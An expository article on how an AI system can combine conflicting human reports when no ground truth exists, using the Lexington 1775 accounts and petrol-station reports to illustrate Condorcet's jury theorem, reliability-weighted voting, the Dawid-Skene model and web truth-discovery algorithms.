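# How an AI system can weigh conflicting human testimony when no ground truth is available

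## The problem of conflicting reports with nothing to check them against

People who describe the same event or judge the same object often contradict one another, and an AI system reading their statements has to form some view of who is right. Sometimes it can check the statements against a trusted record of the right answer, which researchers call ground truth. Often no such record exists, and the system has only their testimony as evidence. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, trace the statistical study of this problem to medicine, where several clinicians classed the same patient as sick or well. Researchers in databases, web search and paid online labelling have since developed their own methods.

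The first shot of the American Revolutionary War is a well-documented case. On the morning of 19 April 1775, British troops met a company of Massachusetts militia on the common at Lexington, somebody fired, and eight militiamen died. Captain John Parker, who commanded the militia, swore six days later that he had ordered his men to disperse and not to fire, and that the troops had killed the eight "without receiving any Provocation therefor from us". The US National Archives holds his statement, which appears in DocsTeach's *Deposition of Captain John Parker Concerning the Battle at Lexington*. Minnesota State's *Conflicting Accounts of Lexington and Concord (1775)* shows that newspapers on the two sides also contradicted each other. The Salem Gazette reported that one or two British officers fired first, with their pistols. The London Gazette reported that colonists fired first, from behind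 a stone wall and from the meeting-house and other houses, wounding one man and hitting Major Pitcairn's horse in two places.

More witnesses do not help much. *The First Shots on 19 April 1775* (2011), a survey of the accounts on the history blog Boston 1775, shows that the British officers disagreed with one another. Pitcairn placed the shots at a meeting-house on the left, Lieutenant Sutherland placed them at the corner of a house to the right of the church, and some officers wrote that it was impossible to know. The provincials all blamed the regulars, but dozens of them had signed the same two depositions. Italie and Casey (2025) reported in *250 years after the start of the Revolutionary War* that still no one knows who fired first. An AI system can collect all these accounts in seconds, but it will then be about as uncertain as the historians.

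AI systems face this problem in three settings. The most familiar is retrieval, where a system searches for documents and answers from what it finds. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used 458 search queries, with an average of 9.2 results each, and had expert annotators mark whether the results conflicted and why. The annotators found incompatible opinions or research findings in 115 cases and misinformation in only 5. The researchers chose queries that were likely to produce conflicts, so these proportions do not describe ordinary searches. Still, a system that treated disagreement as a sign of falsehood would mostly have been wrong in this dataset.

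The same problem arises with human labels, whether developers use them to train a system or to test it. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, study how unreliable labels affect tests of calibration, the match between a system's stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If annotators mark more scans as diseased than a system's probabilities predict, the probabilities may be too low, or the annotators may be too ready to see disease. A larger test set generally doesn't resolve this ambiguity, because the same annotators label the extra scans in the same way.

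Platforms also face this problem with ratings and user reports. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao et al., 2015) gives the example of people reporting whether a particular petrol station has run out of fuel. The service's operator has to decide what to show drivers before anyone has gone to check.

### What "no ground truth" can mean

Neither the reports about the petrol station nor those about the shot at Lexington can be checked against a known answer, though for different reasons. At the petrol station, nobody knows the answer yet, but a driver will arrive and find out. The system can put a probability on the claim today and somebody can score it tomorrow, which also lets the people who sent in reports build a track record.

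Somebody fired first at Lexington, so the question of who did also has an answer, but no one will ever check it. The American Battlefield Trust's *Lexington Green* states: "We will never know who fired that first shot." UMBC's *Who Fired the Shot Heard Round the World?* adds that there is plenty of evidence, but that it is hard to tell which stories are true. It still makes sense to assign a probability to who fired first, though no one will score it, and any track record for the witnesses has to come from other things they said.

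People dispute whether some questions have a correct answer at all. Cattan and colleagues, for example, included a query about whether humans are fundamentally good or evil. If no answer is correct, a source's chance of giving the correct answer has no clear meaning, and a method built on that chance has nothing to estimate. Li and colleagues describe one attempt to get around this problem, in which the truth may differ from user to user and each source gets separate scores for truthfulness, completeness and bias towards a favoured position.

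These situations are easy to confuse. Cattan and colleagues use a single category for conflicting opinions or research outcomes, which covers the good-or-evil question, whether paracetamol works better than placebo, and matters on which historians have reached no consensus. They were interested in how a response should read, and they recommend a neutral summary of the viewpoints for all of these. The category is too broad for weighing testimony. Further trials could settle the paracetamol question, so it makes sense to ask which answer the present evidence favors and how strongly.

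Even the coarser sorting is hard to automate. Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, tested models on sorting 406 queries into the benchmark's five categories. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was right 70% of the time. Every model did badly on misinformation, but only four queries were in that category, too few to conclude much from.

### Sources, claims and reports

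A source is a person or organisation that makes a statement, and one source can produce several documents. A claim is the proposition in dispute. A report is what one source says about one claim, such as Parker's denial of the claim that his militia fired first.

Much apparent conflict disappears once the claim is stated exactly. Cattan and colleagues found search results that gave 1933, 1937 and 1955 for when Toyota "first came", but the full articles were about different events, such as the start of different company divisions and the release of the first cars. Part of the Lexington dispute disappears in the same way. According to Boston 1775, the British officers blamed people behind walls and in buildings, and none accused the men lined up on the green. So the militia deny that a man in Parker's ranks fired first, and the officers do not assert it. The two sides still disagree about whether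 anyone on the provincial side fired before the regulars did.

Reliability is the probability that a source's report on a claim of a given kind is correct. *Label Curation Using Agentic AI* (2026) defines a human annotator's reliability in nearly the same words, and allows for cases where no one knows the correct label. Because a website can be accurate about one kind of fact and inaccurate about another, some methods that Li and colleagues describe give one website several reliabilities.

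Much of what follows depends on whether reports are conditionally independent, meaning that once the true answer is fixed, knowing one source's report doesn't help predict another's. Two good witnesses can meet this condition and still usually agree, because both are tracking the same event. The condition fails when they agree for some other reason. If two witnesses are each right 80% of the time and err independently, both are wrong in 4% of cases (0.2 × 0.2). If one just repeats the other, both are wrong in 20%. Dozens of signatures under two depositions look more like repetition than independent reports.

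### Competence and honesty

A source can give a false report because it does not know the answer, or because it knows the answer and says something else. Li and colleagues note that reliability can mean the probability that a source asserts the truth, that it both knows and tells the truth, or that it intends to tell the truth, and that the choice depends on the application.

A little arithmetic shows how the parts combine. For a yes-or-no claim, let k be the probability that the source believes the right answer (competence) and h the probability that it reports what it believes (honesty). If lying has nothing to do with being mistaken, then

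reliability = k × h + (1 − k) × (1 − h).

The last product covers the case of a liar who is mistaken and so says something true by accident. A source with k = 0.9 and h = 0.7 has a reliability of 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66, and so does a source with k = 0.7 and h = 0.9. The first is well informed but sometimes dishonest, and the second is candid but often confused, yet their reports alone look alike. *GPM* (2020), a statistical model of annotators, treats an extreme case in which someone whose labels are systematically inverted may have misunderstood the task or may be giving wrong labels on purpose.

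The difference matters because a militiaman who mistakes the direction of a shot may well be alone in his error, while an interest in blaming the enemy influences everyone in the company. The biographer Stacy Schiff told Italie and Casey that Samuel Adams and Joseph Warren did all they could to collect witness statements and circulate them quickly, because Adams wanted it clear who the aggressors had been. This makes it risky to treat the depositions as conditionally independent, though it doesn't prove that anyone lied under oath.

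Hu and Ho's *Common sense reasoning about credibility* models a listener who uses a source's testimony to infer its expertise and intentions while also trying to learn the truth. The model predicts that this works only if the listener can anchor the inference in some shared knowledge. This need is general, and the mathematics of combining reports shows why.

### Combining two reports

Suppose for the moment that the reliabilities are known. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of the claim, and its simplest form uses odds. The odds of a claim with probability p are p / (1 − p), so a probability of 80% is odds of 4. If the reports are conditionally independent,

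odds after the reports = odds before × likelihood ratio of each report,

where a report's likelihood ratio is the probability of getting that report if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false.

Suppose a claim has even prior odds. Source A, who is right 80% of the time, says it is true, and source B, who is right 70% of the time, says it is false.

- A says yes with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, a ratio of 4.
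- B says no with probability 0.3 if the claim is true and 0.7 if it is false, a ratio of 0.3 / 0.7, or 1 / 2.33.
- The odds are therefore 4 / 2.33 = 1.71, and the probability of yes is 1.71 / 2.71, about 63%.

The more reliable source's claim is therefore more likely to be true, but only at 63%. Whether that is enough to answer on or a reason to abstain is a separate question, discussed later. The result also depends on the starting odds. If the claim had started at odds of 1 to 3 (25%), the same two reports would have left it at 36%.

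A single figure for reliability is also accurate only if a source errs equally often in both directions, and many do not. Suppose a user reports a fuel shortage in 95% of real shortages, but also in 60% of the cases where there is plenty. This user's "it has run out" multiplies the odds of a shortage by only 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.6, while their "there is fuel" multiplies the odds by 0.05 / 0.40, or one eighth. For such reports, Li and colleagues point to a method that estimates a participant's rates of true and false alarms separately.

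### Why the reports cannot settle it by themselves

The example assumed reliabilities of 80% and 70%. With an answer key, we could estimate these figures by counting how often each source had been right. Without one, trying to infer them from the reports themselves runs into a problem that collecting more reports can't solve.

Any account of who is reliable and what is true can be reversed without changing how the sources behave. Reversing it means switching every true answer between yes and no and replacing each source's reliability p with 1 − p. For example, if a claim is true and a source is right 80% of the time, the source says yes with probability 0.8. In the reversed account, the claim is false and the source is right only 20% of the time, so it still says yes with probability 0.8. The table gives the probability of every combination of reports from A and B under both accounts.

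| Reports | Claim true; A right 80%, B right 70% | Claim false; A right 20%, B right 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| A says yes, B says no | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| A says no, B says yes | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Both say no | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The columns are identical, and would remain so with a thousand sources and a million claims, as long as one also swaps the shares of true and false claims. Anyone who put the reversed reliabilities into Bayes' rule would get 63% for no from the same reports that gave 63% for yes.

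Several papers reach this result. Hanada and Futami point out that relabelling every true answer leaves the observations unchanged, so one must specify an orientation, for example by assuming that one designated annotator says yes more often when the answer is yes. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Streaming Algorithm for Crowdsourced Data Classification*, call it "essential" to assume that labellers say "mostly the truth". Recorded preferences between two options have the same ambiguity. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) models the chance that a recorded preference has been flipped, and can identify that chance only if it is below one half. For example, if the records favour option X 74% of the time, the true preference for X could be 80% with one record in ten flipped, or 20% with nine in ten flipped.

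Every method therefore adds an assumption from outside the reports. The most common is that most sources, or sources on average, do better than chance. This assumption can be implicit. Li and colleagues observe that most algorithms of this family start by weighting all sources equally, which makes the result rely on the majority. Even when an assumption settles whether sources tend to be right or wrong, the reports may contain too little information to estimate how reliable each source is. Bonald and Combes, who estimate reliability from patterns of agreement, also require at least three sources that do better or worse than guessing.

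The assumption that sources do better than chance is usually reasonable for paid workers sorting photographs, but less so when the questions are hard or the sources have a stake in the answer. Li and colleagues cite an information-extraction task in which 62% of the correct responses were each given by only one or two of the 18 competing systems. At Lexington, the majority view among the surviving witnesses depends on who collected statements, and nobody recorded the impressions of the British enlisted men. A few claims with known answers, where available, would give the system something to check reports against, as would one source it has independent reason to trust. Each method in the following sections uses a different substitute for the missing answers.

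## Majority votes and votes weighted by known reliability

The simplest way to settle a disagreement without an answer key is to count the reports on each side and go with the majority. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when this should succeed, and most later research on voting about questions of fact starts from his result.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem concerns a claim that is either true or false and an odd number of sources who each vote once. It assumes that every source has the same reliability p, that p is above one half, and that the sources are right or wrong independently. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the number of sources and approaches 1. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, also give the theorem's other two cases. If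 p is below one half, this probability falls towards 0 as the number of sources grows, and if p is exactly one half, it stays at one half.

For n sources the probability comes from the binomial formula, which adds up the chances of every outcome in which more than half are right:

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k sources are right.

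| Reliability of each source | 1 source | 3 sources | 11 sources | 101 sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 80% | 90% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.60 | 60% | 65% | 75% | 98% |
| 0.51 | 51% | 51.5% | 53% | 58% |
| 0.40 | 40% | 35% | 25% | 2% |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. By the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes settles near p, the probability that each vote is correct, as the number of votes grows. If p is above one half, the correct side therefore ends up with the majority.

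Suppose a system has heard from one source with a reliability of 0.6 and then consults two more of the same reliability. The new sources change the majority verdict only if both disagree with the first. The first source is wrong 40% of the time, and both new sources are right with probability 0.36, so they correct an error in 14.4% of cases. The first source is right 60% of the time, and both new sources are wrong with probability 0.16, so they overturn a correct verdict in 9.6% of cases. Accuracy therefore rises from 60% to 64.8%. Each later pair works the same way, since two votes can overturn a majority only when it rests on a single vote. If each source has reliability p, the ratio of corrections to new errors is p to 1 − p, so extra votes lower accuracy when p is below one half.

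The figures in the table are forecasts made before anyone has voted. Once the votes are in, an AI system can use the counts to make a better estimate. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) includes a theorem that larger majorities are more likely to be right, and under Condorcet's assumptions Bayes' rule shows that only the difference between the two counts matters. If each source has a reliability of 0.6 and the prior odds are even, each vote of margin multiplies the majority's odds of being right by 1.5. A split of 51 to 50 therefore gives the majority a 60% chance of being right, the same as a single source, while 11 to 0 and 56 to 45 both give about 99%.

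### Questions on which most sources are wrong

The theorem assumes, but does not show, that p is above one half. This assumption takes the place of an answer key, and for some kinds of question it is false. Hosseini, Shah and colleagues (2021) point out in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* that a majority often say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but Philadelphia is much better known, and people who assume the most famous city is the capital will all make the same mistake. Asking more of them makes the wrong answer look more secure. Trick questions are designed to have this effect, because their wording suggests an answer that a careful reader would reject.

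Specialist questions are less clear-cut, because a minority of experts can sometimes decide a vote. Suppose 10 people in a group of 100 know the answer. If the other 90 guess at random, their votes roughly cancel out, and the experts' votes make the majority right about 83% of the time. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Romaniega Sancho, 2021) describes this case, usually called the "miracle of aggregation". It depends on the non-experts guessing at random. If they instead share a misconception that leaves each of them right only 40% of the time, the group's average reliability is 0.46 and the majority is right only about 17% of the time.

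Average reliability is the right measure for judging a large group's majority vote. Grofman and colleagues report a general version of the theorem in which reliabilities can differ in any way. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 1 if average reliability stays above one half and 0 if it stays below. In a small group, the majority can be wrong more often than right even when the average is above one half. Three sources with reliabilities of 1, 0.28 and 0.28 average 0.52, yet their majority is right only 48% of the time, because the two weak sources outvote the perfect one whenever both are wrong.

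A good overall record doesn't guarantee that a source will do better than chance on the question at hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry distinguishes competence over questions in general from competence on a specific type, such as criminal cases with lying witnesses who seem honest. Suppose sources are right 70% of the time on four out of five questions and 30% of the time on the fifth, where the available evidence is misleading. Each source is right 62% of the time overall, so Condorcet's theorem seems to imply that a large enough crowd is nearly certain to be right. But the crowd will be right on the four easy questions and wrong on the misleading one, so it can be right at most 80% of the time. According to the entry, majorities can become more reliable as they grow without ever becoming infallible.

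Romaniega Sancho finds that the theorem's conclusion has probability zero if each voter's reliability is drawn independently from a distribution centred on one half, which favours neither competence nor incompetence. The average reliability then stays so close to one half that the vote never becomes decisive, however many people take part. This starting point may be too pessimistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry takes the view that people are probably right more often than not across the questions they would normally answer. Under either view, a system that knows nothing about its sources still needs some evidence about the type of question. A presumption of competence is easy to defend for the number of days in a week, but much harder to defend for the side effects of a rarely used drug.

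### The best weights when reliabilities are known

Simple majority voting ignores differences in reliability between sources. Those reliabilities may be known, perhaps because someone has checked the sources' reports on other claims of the same kind. Weighting votes by reliability then requires no answer key for the disputed claim, but it assumes that a source's record on checkable claims carries over to the one nobody can check.

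The best weights follow from the same odds form of Bayes' rule as before, in which each report multiplies or divides the claim's odds by p / (1 − p). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log-odds after the reports = log-odds before + (sum of w over sources who affirm) − (sum of w over sources who deny),

where w = log(p / (1 − p)).

If the claim starts at even odds, it is more likely true than false exactly when those who affirm it have more total weight than those who deny it. A system that follows this rule picks the more probable answer for every possible pattern of reports, so no other rule applied to the same reports can be right more often. If the claim starts at uneven odds, the weights stay the same, but the answer that started out less likely needs more than a bare weighted majority to win.

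Berend and Kontorovich's *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) credits the result to Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush, who published it in 1982. Shapley and Grofman also cite a 1979 proof by Shapley. Grofman, Owen and Feld surveyed related theorems in 1983. Researchers still use these weights to combine the outputs of several classifiers, and *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) derives them again.

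The weights grow slowly in the middle of the range and steeply near certainty. The table uses natural logarithms, though any base gives the same decisions.

| Reliability | Weight | Equivalent number of sources at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | −0.41 | −1 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 2.1 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 3.4 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 5.4 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 11.3 |

Suppose one source with a reliability of 0.9 says a claim is true and five sources with reliabilities of 0.6 say it is false. The single source multiplies the odds by 9, and the five together divide them by 1.5⁵, or 7.6. The resulting odds are 1.19, so the claim has a 54% probability of being true. If a sixth source with the same reliability joins the five, the divisor rises to 11.4, the odds fall to 0.79, and the probability falls to 44%. A system that reported only the more likely answer would hide how uncertain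 both results are.

Weak sources can improve on the accuracy of strong ones when votes are weighted by reliability. Shapley and Grofman give the example of a group with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. Following one of the best members gives an accuracy of 90.0%, compared with 87.7% for a simple majority and 92.7% for a weighted vote. Under the weighted rule, the two strong members decide whenever they agree, and when they disagree the other three break the tie.

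Different weights can lead to the same decisions in this group. Shapley and Grofman show that giving each strong member 0.47 and each weak one 0.02 is equivalent to giving them 0.26 and 0.16, because the same combinations of members win either way. In other groups, a modest change in one member's reliability changes which rule is best. With reliabilities of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, the best policy is to follow the third member and ignore the others. If the first member's reliability rises to 0.65, a simple majority becomes optimal, with an accuracy of 71.9%.

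### Misjudged weights and the case for equal ones

In practice the reliabilities are estimates, and an error in them can reverse the verdict. If the strong source facing five opponents is really right 85% of the time instead of 90%, the claim's probability is 43%, and a system that used the higher figure would back the less likely side. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) is mainly about how to choose weights from estimated reliabilities. In its model, judges rate each expert by how often they expect to agree with that expert, so a misinformed judge will tend to favour experts who are misinformed in the same way.

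Reliability estimates near 0 or 1 are the most dangerous. A source that has answered ten out of ten test questions correctly has an observed reliability of 1, so its weight, log(1/0), is infinite, and it would overrule any number of sources with less than perfect records. Yet a source that is right only 80% of the time has about an 11% chance of getting ten out of ten.

Berend and Kontorovich offer a remedy that starts from a prior belief about reliability and updates it with the record. For a source with k correct answers out of m, the weight becomes

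w = log((α + k) / (β + m − k)),

where α and β act like imaginary right and wrong answers that the source has already given. With α = 6 and β = 4, a prior centred on 0.6, a perfect ten out of ten gives log(16/4), the weight of a source with a reliability of 0.8. A source with no record gets log(6/4), the weight for 0.6. This formula also explains when equal weights are correct. If the system has no records and no other reason to tell the sources apart, they all get the same weight, and the weighted vote becomes a simple majority.

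Unadjusted log-odds weights can need a long record before they are worth using. Berend and Kontorovich simulated committees of five experts and compared these weights with a cruder rule that weights each expert by observed reliability minus one half. When they drew the experts' reliabilities evenly from 0 to 1, the log-odds weights needed about 60 past answers per expert to become more accurate than the cruder rule. In a second experiment, with reliabilities chosen to put the cruder rule at the greatest disadvantage, they needed about 13. The weights with a prior beat both rules at every record length in the first experiment, but there the prior matched the way the reliabilities were drawn, and a real system won't have such a match. Berend and Kontorovich also conjecture that the cruder rule, given the true reliabilities, never loses more than 1/16 in accuracy, or about six percentage points.

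Equal weights are therefore the safer choice when records are short or the sources are similar in quality. Shapley and Grofman add that a simple majority may come close to the best possible accuracy in a large group. Equal weights do badly when a few sources are far better than the rest, as in Shapley and Grofman's group of five, and they don't help when most sources share a misconception.

The log-odds rule can correct for misconceptions, but its method is risky. A source with a reliability of 0.4 gets a negative weight, so the system counts its yes as a no. This is mathematically sound if the 0.4 is accurate and the source keeps making the same errors. But a source that knew about the rule could exploit it by reporting the opposite of what it wanted the system to conclude. Romaniega Sancho considers it problematic in real life to reverse people's votes and proposes weights that never fall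 below 1, rise with competence and contain some random error. He proves that such weights can lead the majority to the right answer under almost any pattern of incompetence. However, somebody must be able to tell, at least roughly, who is more competent.

### Counting statements and counting sources

The calculations above count each source once, but an AI system that searches the web retrieves documents, and several of them may come from the same source. Suppose a source with a reliability of 0.6 publishes the same denial in six articles, while a source with a reliability of 0.9 affirms the claim once. If the system treats the six articles as six sources, it will give the claim a 44% probability and reject it. If it counts each source once, the odds are 9 / 1.5 = 6, and the claim is 86% likely to be true. The five extra articles add no information, because anyone who had read the first could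 have predicted what they said.

Merging documents by author or publisher removes only the most obvious double counting. Different people can also repeat a single original report, as the militiamen who signed shared depositions at Lexington may have done. Correcting for that requires methods described in a later section.

People are also inclined to count statements. They tend to judge a statement truer if they have met it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) had college students rate 60 plausible statements on each of three occasions, two weeks apart. Twenty statements appeared every time and the others were new. On a seven-point scale, the average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7, while ratings of the new ones stayed about level. The rise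 occurred for both true and false statements, though the students had learned nothing about either in between.

The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to process and that people take this ease as a sign of truth. In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found that repetition raised the ratings even of falsehoods that participants had the knowledge to reject. They used statements that contradicted well-known facts and checked afterwards what each participant knew.

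The effect is reliable but moderate. In *The Truth About the Truth*, Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010) pooled 51 studies and found that people rated repeated statements about half a standard deviation truer than new ones. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) followed 567 people in a preregistered study, *The Trajectory of Truth*. Repeated statements averaged 4.52 on a seven-point truth scale and new ones 4.14, and the gap shrank as the delay grew from a few minutes to a month. A shift of 0.4 points will seldom turn firm disbelief into belief, but it can change a judgment that was already close. Language models also have a repetition bias, which a later section covers.

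By Bayes' rule, repetition is still evidence for a claim to the extent that true claims of that kind circulate more than false ones. If a true report of a fuel shortage typically reaches the system from six drivers and a false one from two, six reports are good evidence of a shortage. If an advertiser pays for the repetition, the number of repeats depends on the budget and would be the same whether the claim was true or false.

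Frequency is also more informative when there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose a question has four possible answers, and each source is right 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of the three wrong answers at random. Two independent sources agree on the right answer with probability 0.16, and on the same wrong answer with probability 3 × 0.04 = 0.12. An answer they agree on is therefore right 57% of the time, although each source alone is usually wrong. On a yes-or-no question, an answer that two sources with the same reliability agree on would be right only 31% of the time. The benefit depends on errors being spread across different wrong answers, so it disappears when most of the people who are wrong give the same wrong answer, as they do with Philadelphia.

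## Estimating who is reliable from patterns of agreement

A weighted vote requires an estimate of each source's reliability. Without an answer key, a system cannot count how often a source has been right, but it can count how often two sources agree. If sources make their mistakes independently, accurate sources will agree with each other more often than inaccurate ones do, and the agreement rates among three sources are enough to work out how reliable each one is.

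### Three sources

Two sources agree on a yes-or-no claim when both are right or both are wrong. With reliabilities p₁ and p₂, this happens with probability p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). The formula gets simpler with b = 2p − 1, which is 1 for a source that is always right, 0 for one that guesses and −1 for one that is always wrong:

2 × agreement rate − 1 = b₁ × b₂.

A single pair leaves two unknowns and one equation. An agreement rate of 0.74 fits reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, but it also fits two sources that are each right about 85% of the time. A third source adds one unknown and two equations. Suppose A and B agree on 74% of claims, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The three products are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, and

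b for A = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = √0.64 = 0.8,

so A has a reliability of 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.8 for B and 0.7 for C.

The square root could also be −0.8, which would give the three sources reliabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so the reversal problem remains. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, choose the sign by assuming that sources are better than random on average. They use the method to label training data from rough rules, such as searching television captions for "Bernie Sanders" to find interviews with him. When there are more than three sources, they solve every group of three and take the mean or median. Because the formula needs no repeated guessing, it ran 170 times faster on average than earlier methods on their simpler tasks.

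The formula is sensitive to chance when sources share few claims. With 50 claims, B and C should agree on 31, but they could easily agree on only 28 by chance. The product for that pair would then be 0.12 instead of 0.24, and A's estimated reliability would be 1.07, which is impossible for a probability.

The method also assumes that a source errs equally often in both directions. The driver who reports a shortage too readily breaks this assumption. Estimating two error rates per source, one for each direction, solves this problem. Hanada and Futami show that three informative annotators are still enough. The covariances of the three pairs, together with a third-order statistic measuring how all three vary jointly, determine what share of the claims is true, up to one ambiguity. They can't distinguish a share of 30%, for example, from one of 70%.

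### The Dawid-Skene model

The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the model behind that result in 1979 as a way to estimate observers' error rates. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) describes it as one of the most influential models in the field. The model gives each source an error table, or confusion matrix, which lists how often the source gives each possible answer for each possible truth. For yes-or-no claims, the table reduces to two numbers: how often the source says yes when the answer is yes, and how often it says yes when the answer is no.

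*DAiSEE* (2016), a project that used the method to label how engaged people look in video clips, sets out the procedure in four steps:

1. Estimate the most likely answer to each question from the reports.
2. Treat those answers as correct and compute each source's error rates.
3. Recompute the answers, taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a stopping rule applies.

The first answers usually come from a majority vote. Later answers are probabilities, so a claim that is 60% likely to be true counts as 0.6 of a true claim and 0.4 of a false one in the error tables.

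Take three drivers who report on ten petrol stations.

| Stations | A | B | C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | out | out | out | out |
| 4–5 | fuel | fuel | fuel | fuel |
| 6–7 | fuel | out | fuel | fuel |
| 8–9 | fuel | fuel | out | fuel |
| 10 | fuel | out | out | out |

The majority puts four stations out of fuel and six in supply. By that standard A missed one shortage in four and raised no false alarms, while B and C each caught all four shortages but raised two false alarms in six. The recomputed answer for station 10 compares two products, each of which multiplies the share of stations in that state by the chance of the three reports:

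- Out of fuel: 0.4 × 1/4 × 1 × 1 = 0.1.
- In supply: 0.6 × 1 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.067.

The probability that station 10 is out of fuel is therefore 0.1 / 0.167, or 60%. The other nine answers do not change. For example, A reports a shortage at stations 1 to 3, and A has no false alarms.

In the second round, station 10 counts as 0.6 of a shortage.

| Estimate | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|
| Share of stations out of fuel | 0.40 | 0.36 |
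| Shortages that A reports | 3/4 | 3/3.6 = 0.83 |
| False alarms from A | 0/6 | 0/6.4 |
| Shortages that B reports (same for C) | 4/4 | 3.6/3.6 |
| False alarms from B (same for C) | 2/6 | 2.4/6.4 = 0.375 |
| Probability that station 10 is out | 60% | 40% |

After two rounds, A's lone report has overturned the majority. Further rounds give 28% and 20%, and the figure keeps falling towards zero. This makes some sense, because B and C each raise so many false alarms that we would expect them to raise one together at about one of the seven remaining stations. But ten stations are far too few to justify near-certainty. A zero in an error table has the same effect as an infinite weight. A prior like the one Berend and Kontorovich add to past records would soften that effect.

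The procedure is a case of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method for estimating a model with hidden quantities. It looks for the error rates that make the observed reports most probable. *Ensemble learning using individual neonatal data for seizure detection* (2022) applies it not to human observers but to computer models that detect seizures in newborns. *SkillAggregation* (2024), which combines language models' judgments without reference answers, includes a version that skips the majority vote and starts each source at a random accuracy between 0.5 and 1, a range that reflects the assumption that sources beat chance.

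### Truth discovery on the web

Database researchers use the term truth discovery for combining data from sources that disagree, such as websites that list different authors for a book or different arrival times for a flight. Their algorithms estimate the true values and the reliability of the sources together. Yin, Han and Yu published an early example, TruthFinder, in 2008. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (Waguih and Berti-Équille, 2014) lists TruthFinder's steps, with every source starting at a trust score of 0.8.

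TruthFinder first multiplies together the chances that each source supporting a value is wrong. Two sources with a trust of 0.8 each give 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and three give 0.008. TruthFinder turns this product into a score that rises with support, then adds part of the score of similar values, so that a source listing two of a book's authors partly supports another that lists all three. It then converts the result into a confidence between 0 and 1. Each source's new trust is the average confidence of the values it provides, and the cycle repeats until the trust scores settle.

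TruthFinder does not count a report for one value directly against rival values. Later algorithms change this and other assumptions. Accu treats a vote for one value as a vote against the others and gives less weight to votes that were probably copied. Its variant AccuNoDep ignores copying, while AccuSim also considers how similar the values are. 3-Estimates extends the earlier 2-Estimates by allowing some facts to be harder than others. SimpleLCA gives each source a probability of being honest, and the related GuessLCA gives more credit for getting hard claims right. Most of these methods assume that every question has exactly one true value. Fang and Wang (2017) point out in *SmartMTD* that this assumption is a poor fit for questions about a person's children or a film's cast, since a source can give an incomplete list in which every name is correct.

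The choice of weighting formula can decide which answer wins. Li and colleagues' survey illustrates truth discovery with three sources on the birthplaces of six politicians. Sources 1 and 3 say that Barack Obama was born in Kenya, Source 2 says Hawaii, and in the survey's table truth discovery correctly picks Hawaii. Five of the politicians have a majority answer. Sources 2 and 3 each match it on four and Source 1 on two, so if sources are weighted by these matches, Sources 2 and 3 cancel out and Source 1 decides the result. With the log-odds weights for yes-or-no claims, Source 1 gets a negative weight and Hawaii wins. With the corresponding weights for questions that have three or more possible answers, being right 40% of the time is better than chance, so Source 1 gets a positive weight and Kenya wins.

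### Closeness to other sources

Meir, Amir and colleagues (2019), in *General-Domain Truth Discovery via Average Proximity*, found that a much simpler measure also tracks competence. They compute how far each source's answers are, on average, from everyone else's. On yes-or-no claims this distance is just the share of claims on which the source disagrees with the others. If a source has error rate f, the group's average error rate is μ and errors are independent, then

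expected disagreement = μ + (1 − 2μ) × f.

In a group with an average error rate of 30%, a source that errs 10% of the time will disagree with the others on about 34% of claims, and a source that guesses will disagree on 50%. Meir and colleagues call this the Anna Karenina principle, after Tolstoy's line about happy families, because good sources resemble one another and bad ones err in different ways. They convert these disagreement rates into weights and take a weighted vote. The same approach works for rankings, measurements and translated sentences, where an error table would be hard to define.

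Under the formula, closeness indicates reliability only when the average error rate is below 50%. At 50%, every source disagrees with the others equally often, so closeness carries no information. At 60%, a source that errs 10% of the time disagrees with the others on 58% of claims, while one that errs 70% of the time disagrees on only 46%, so the worse source looks better.

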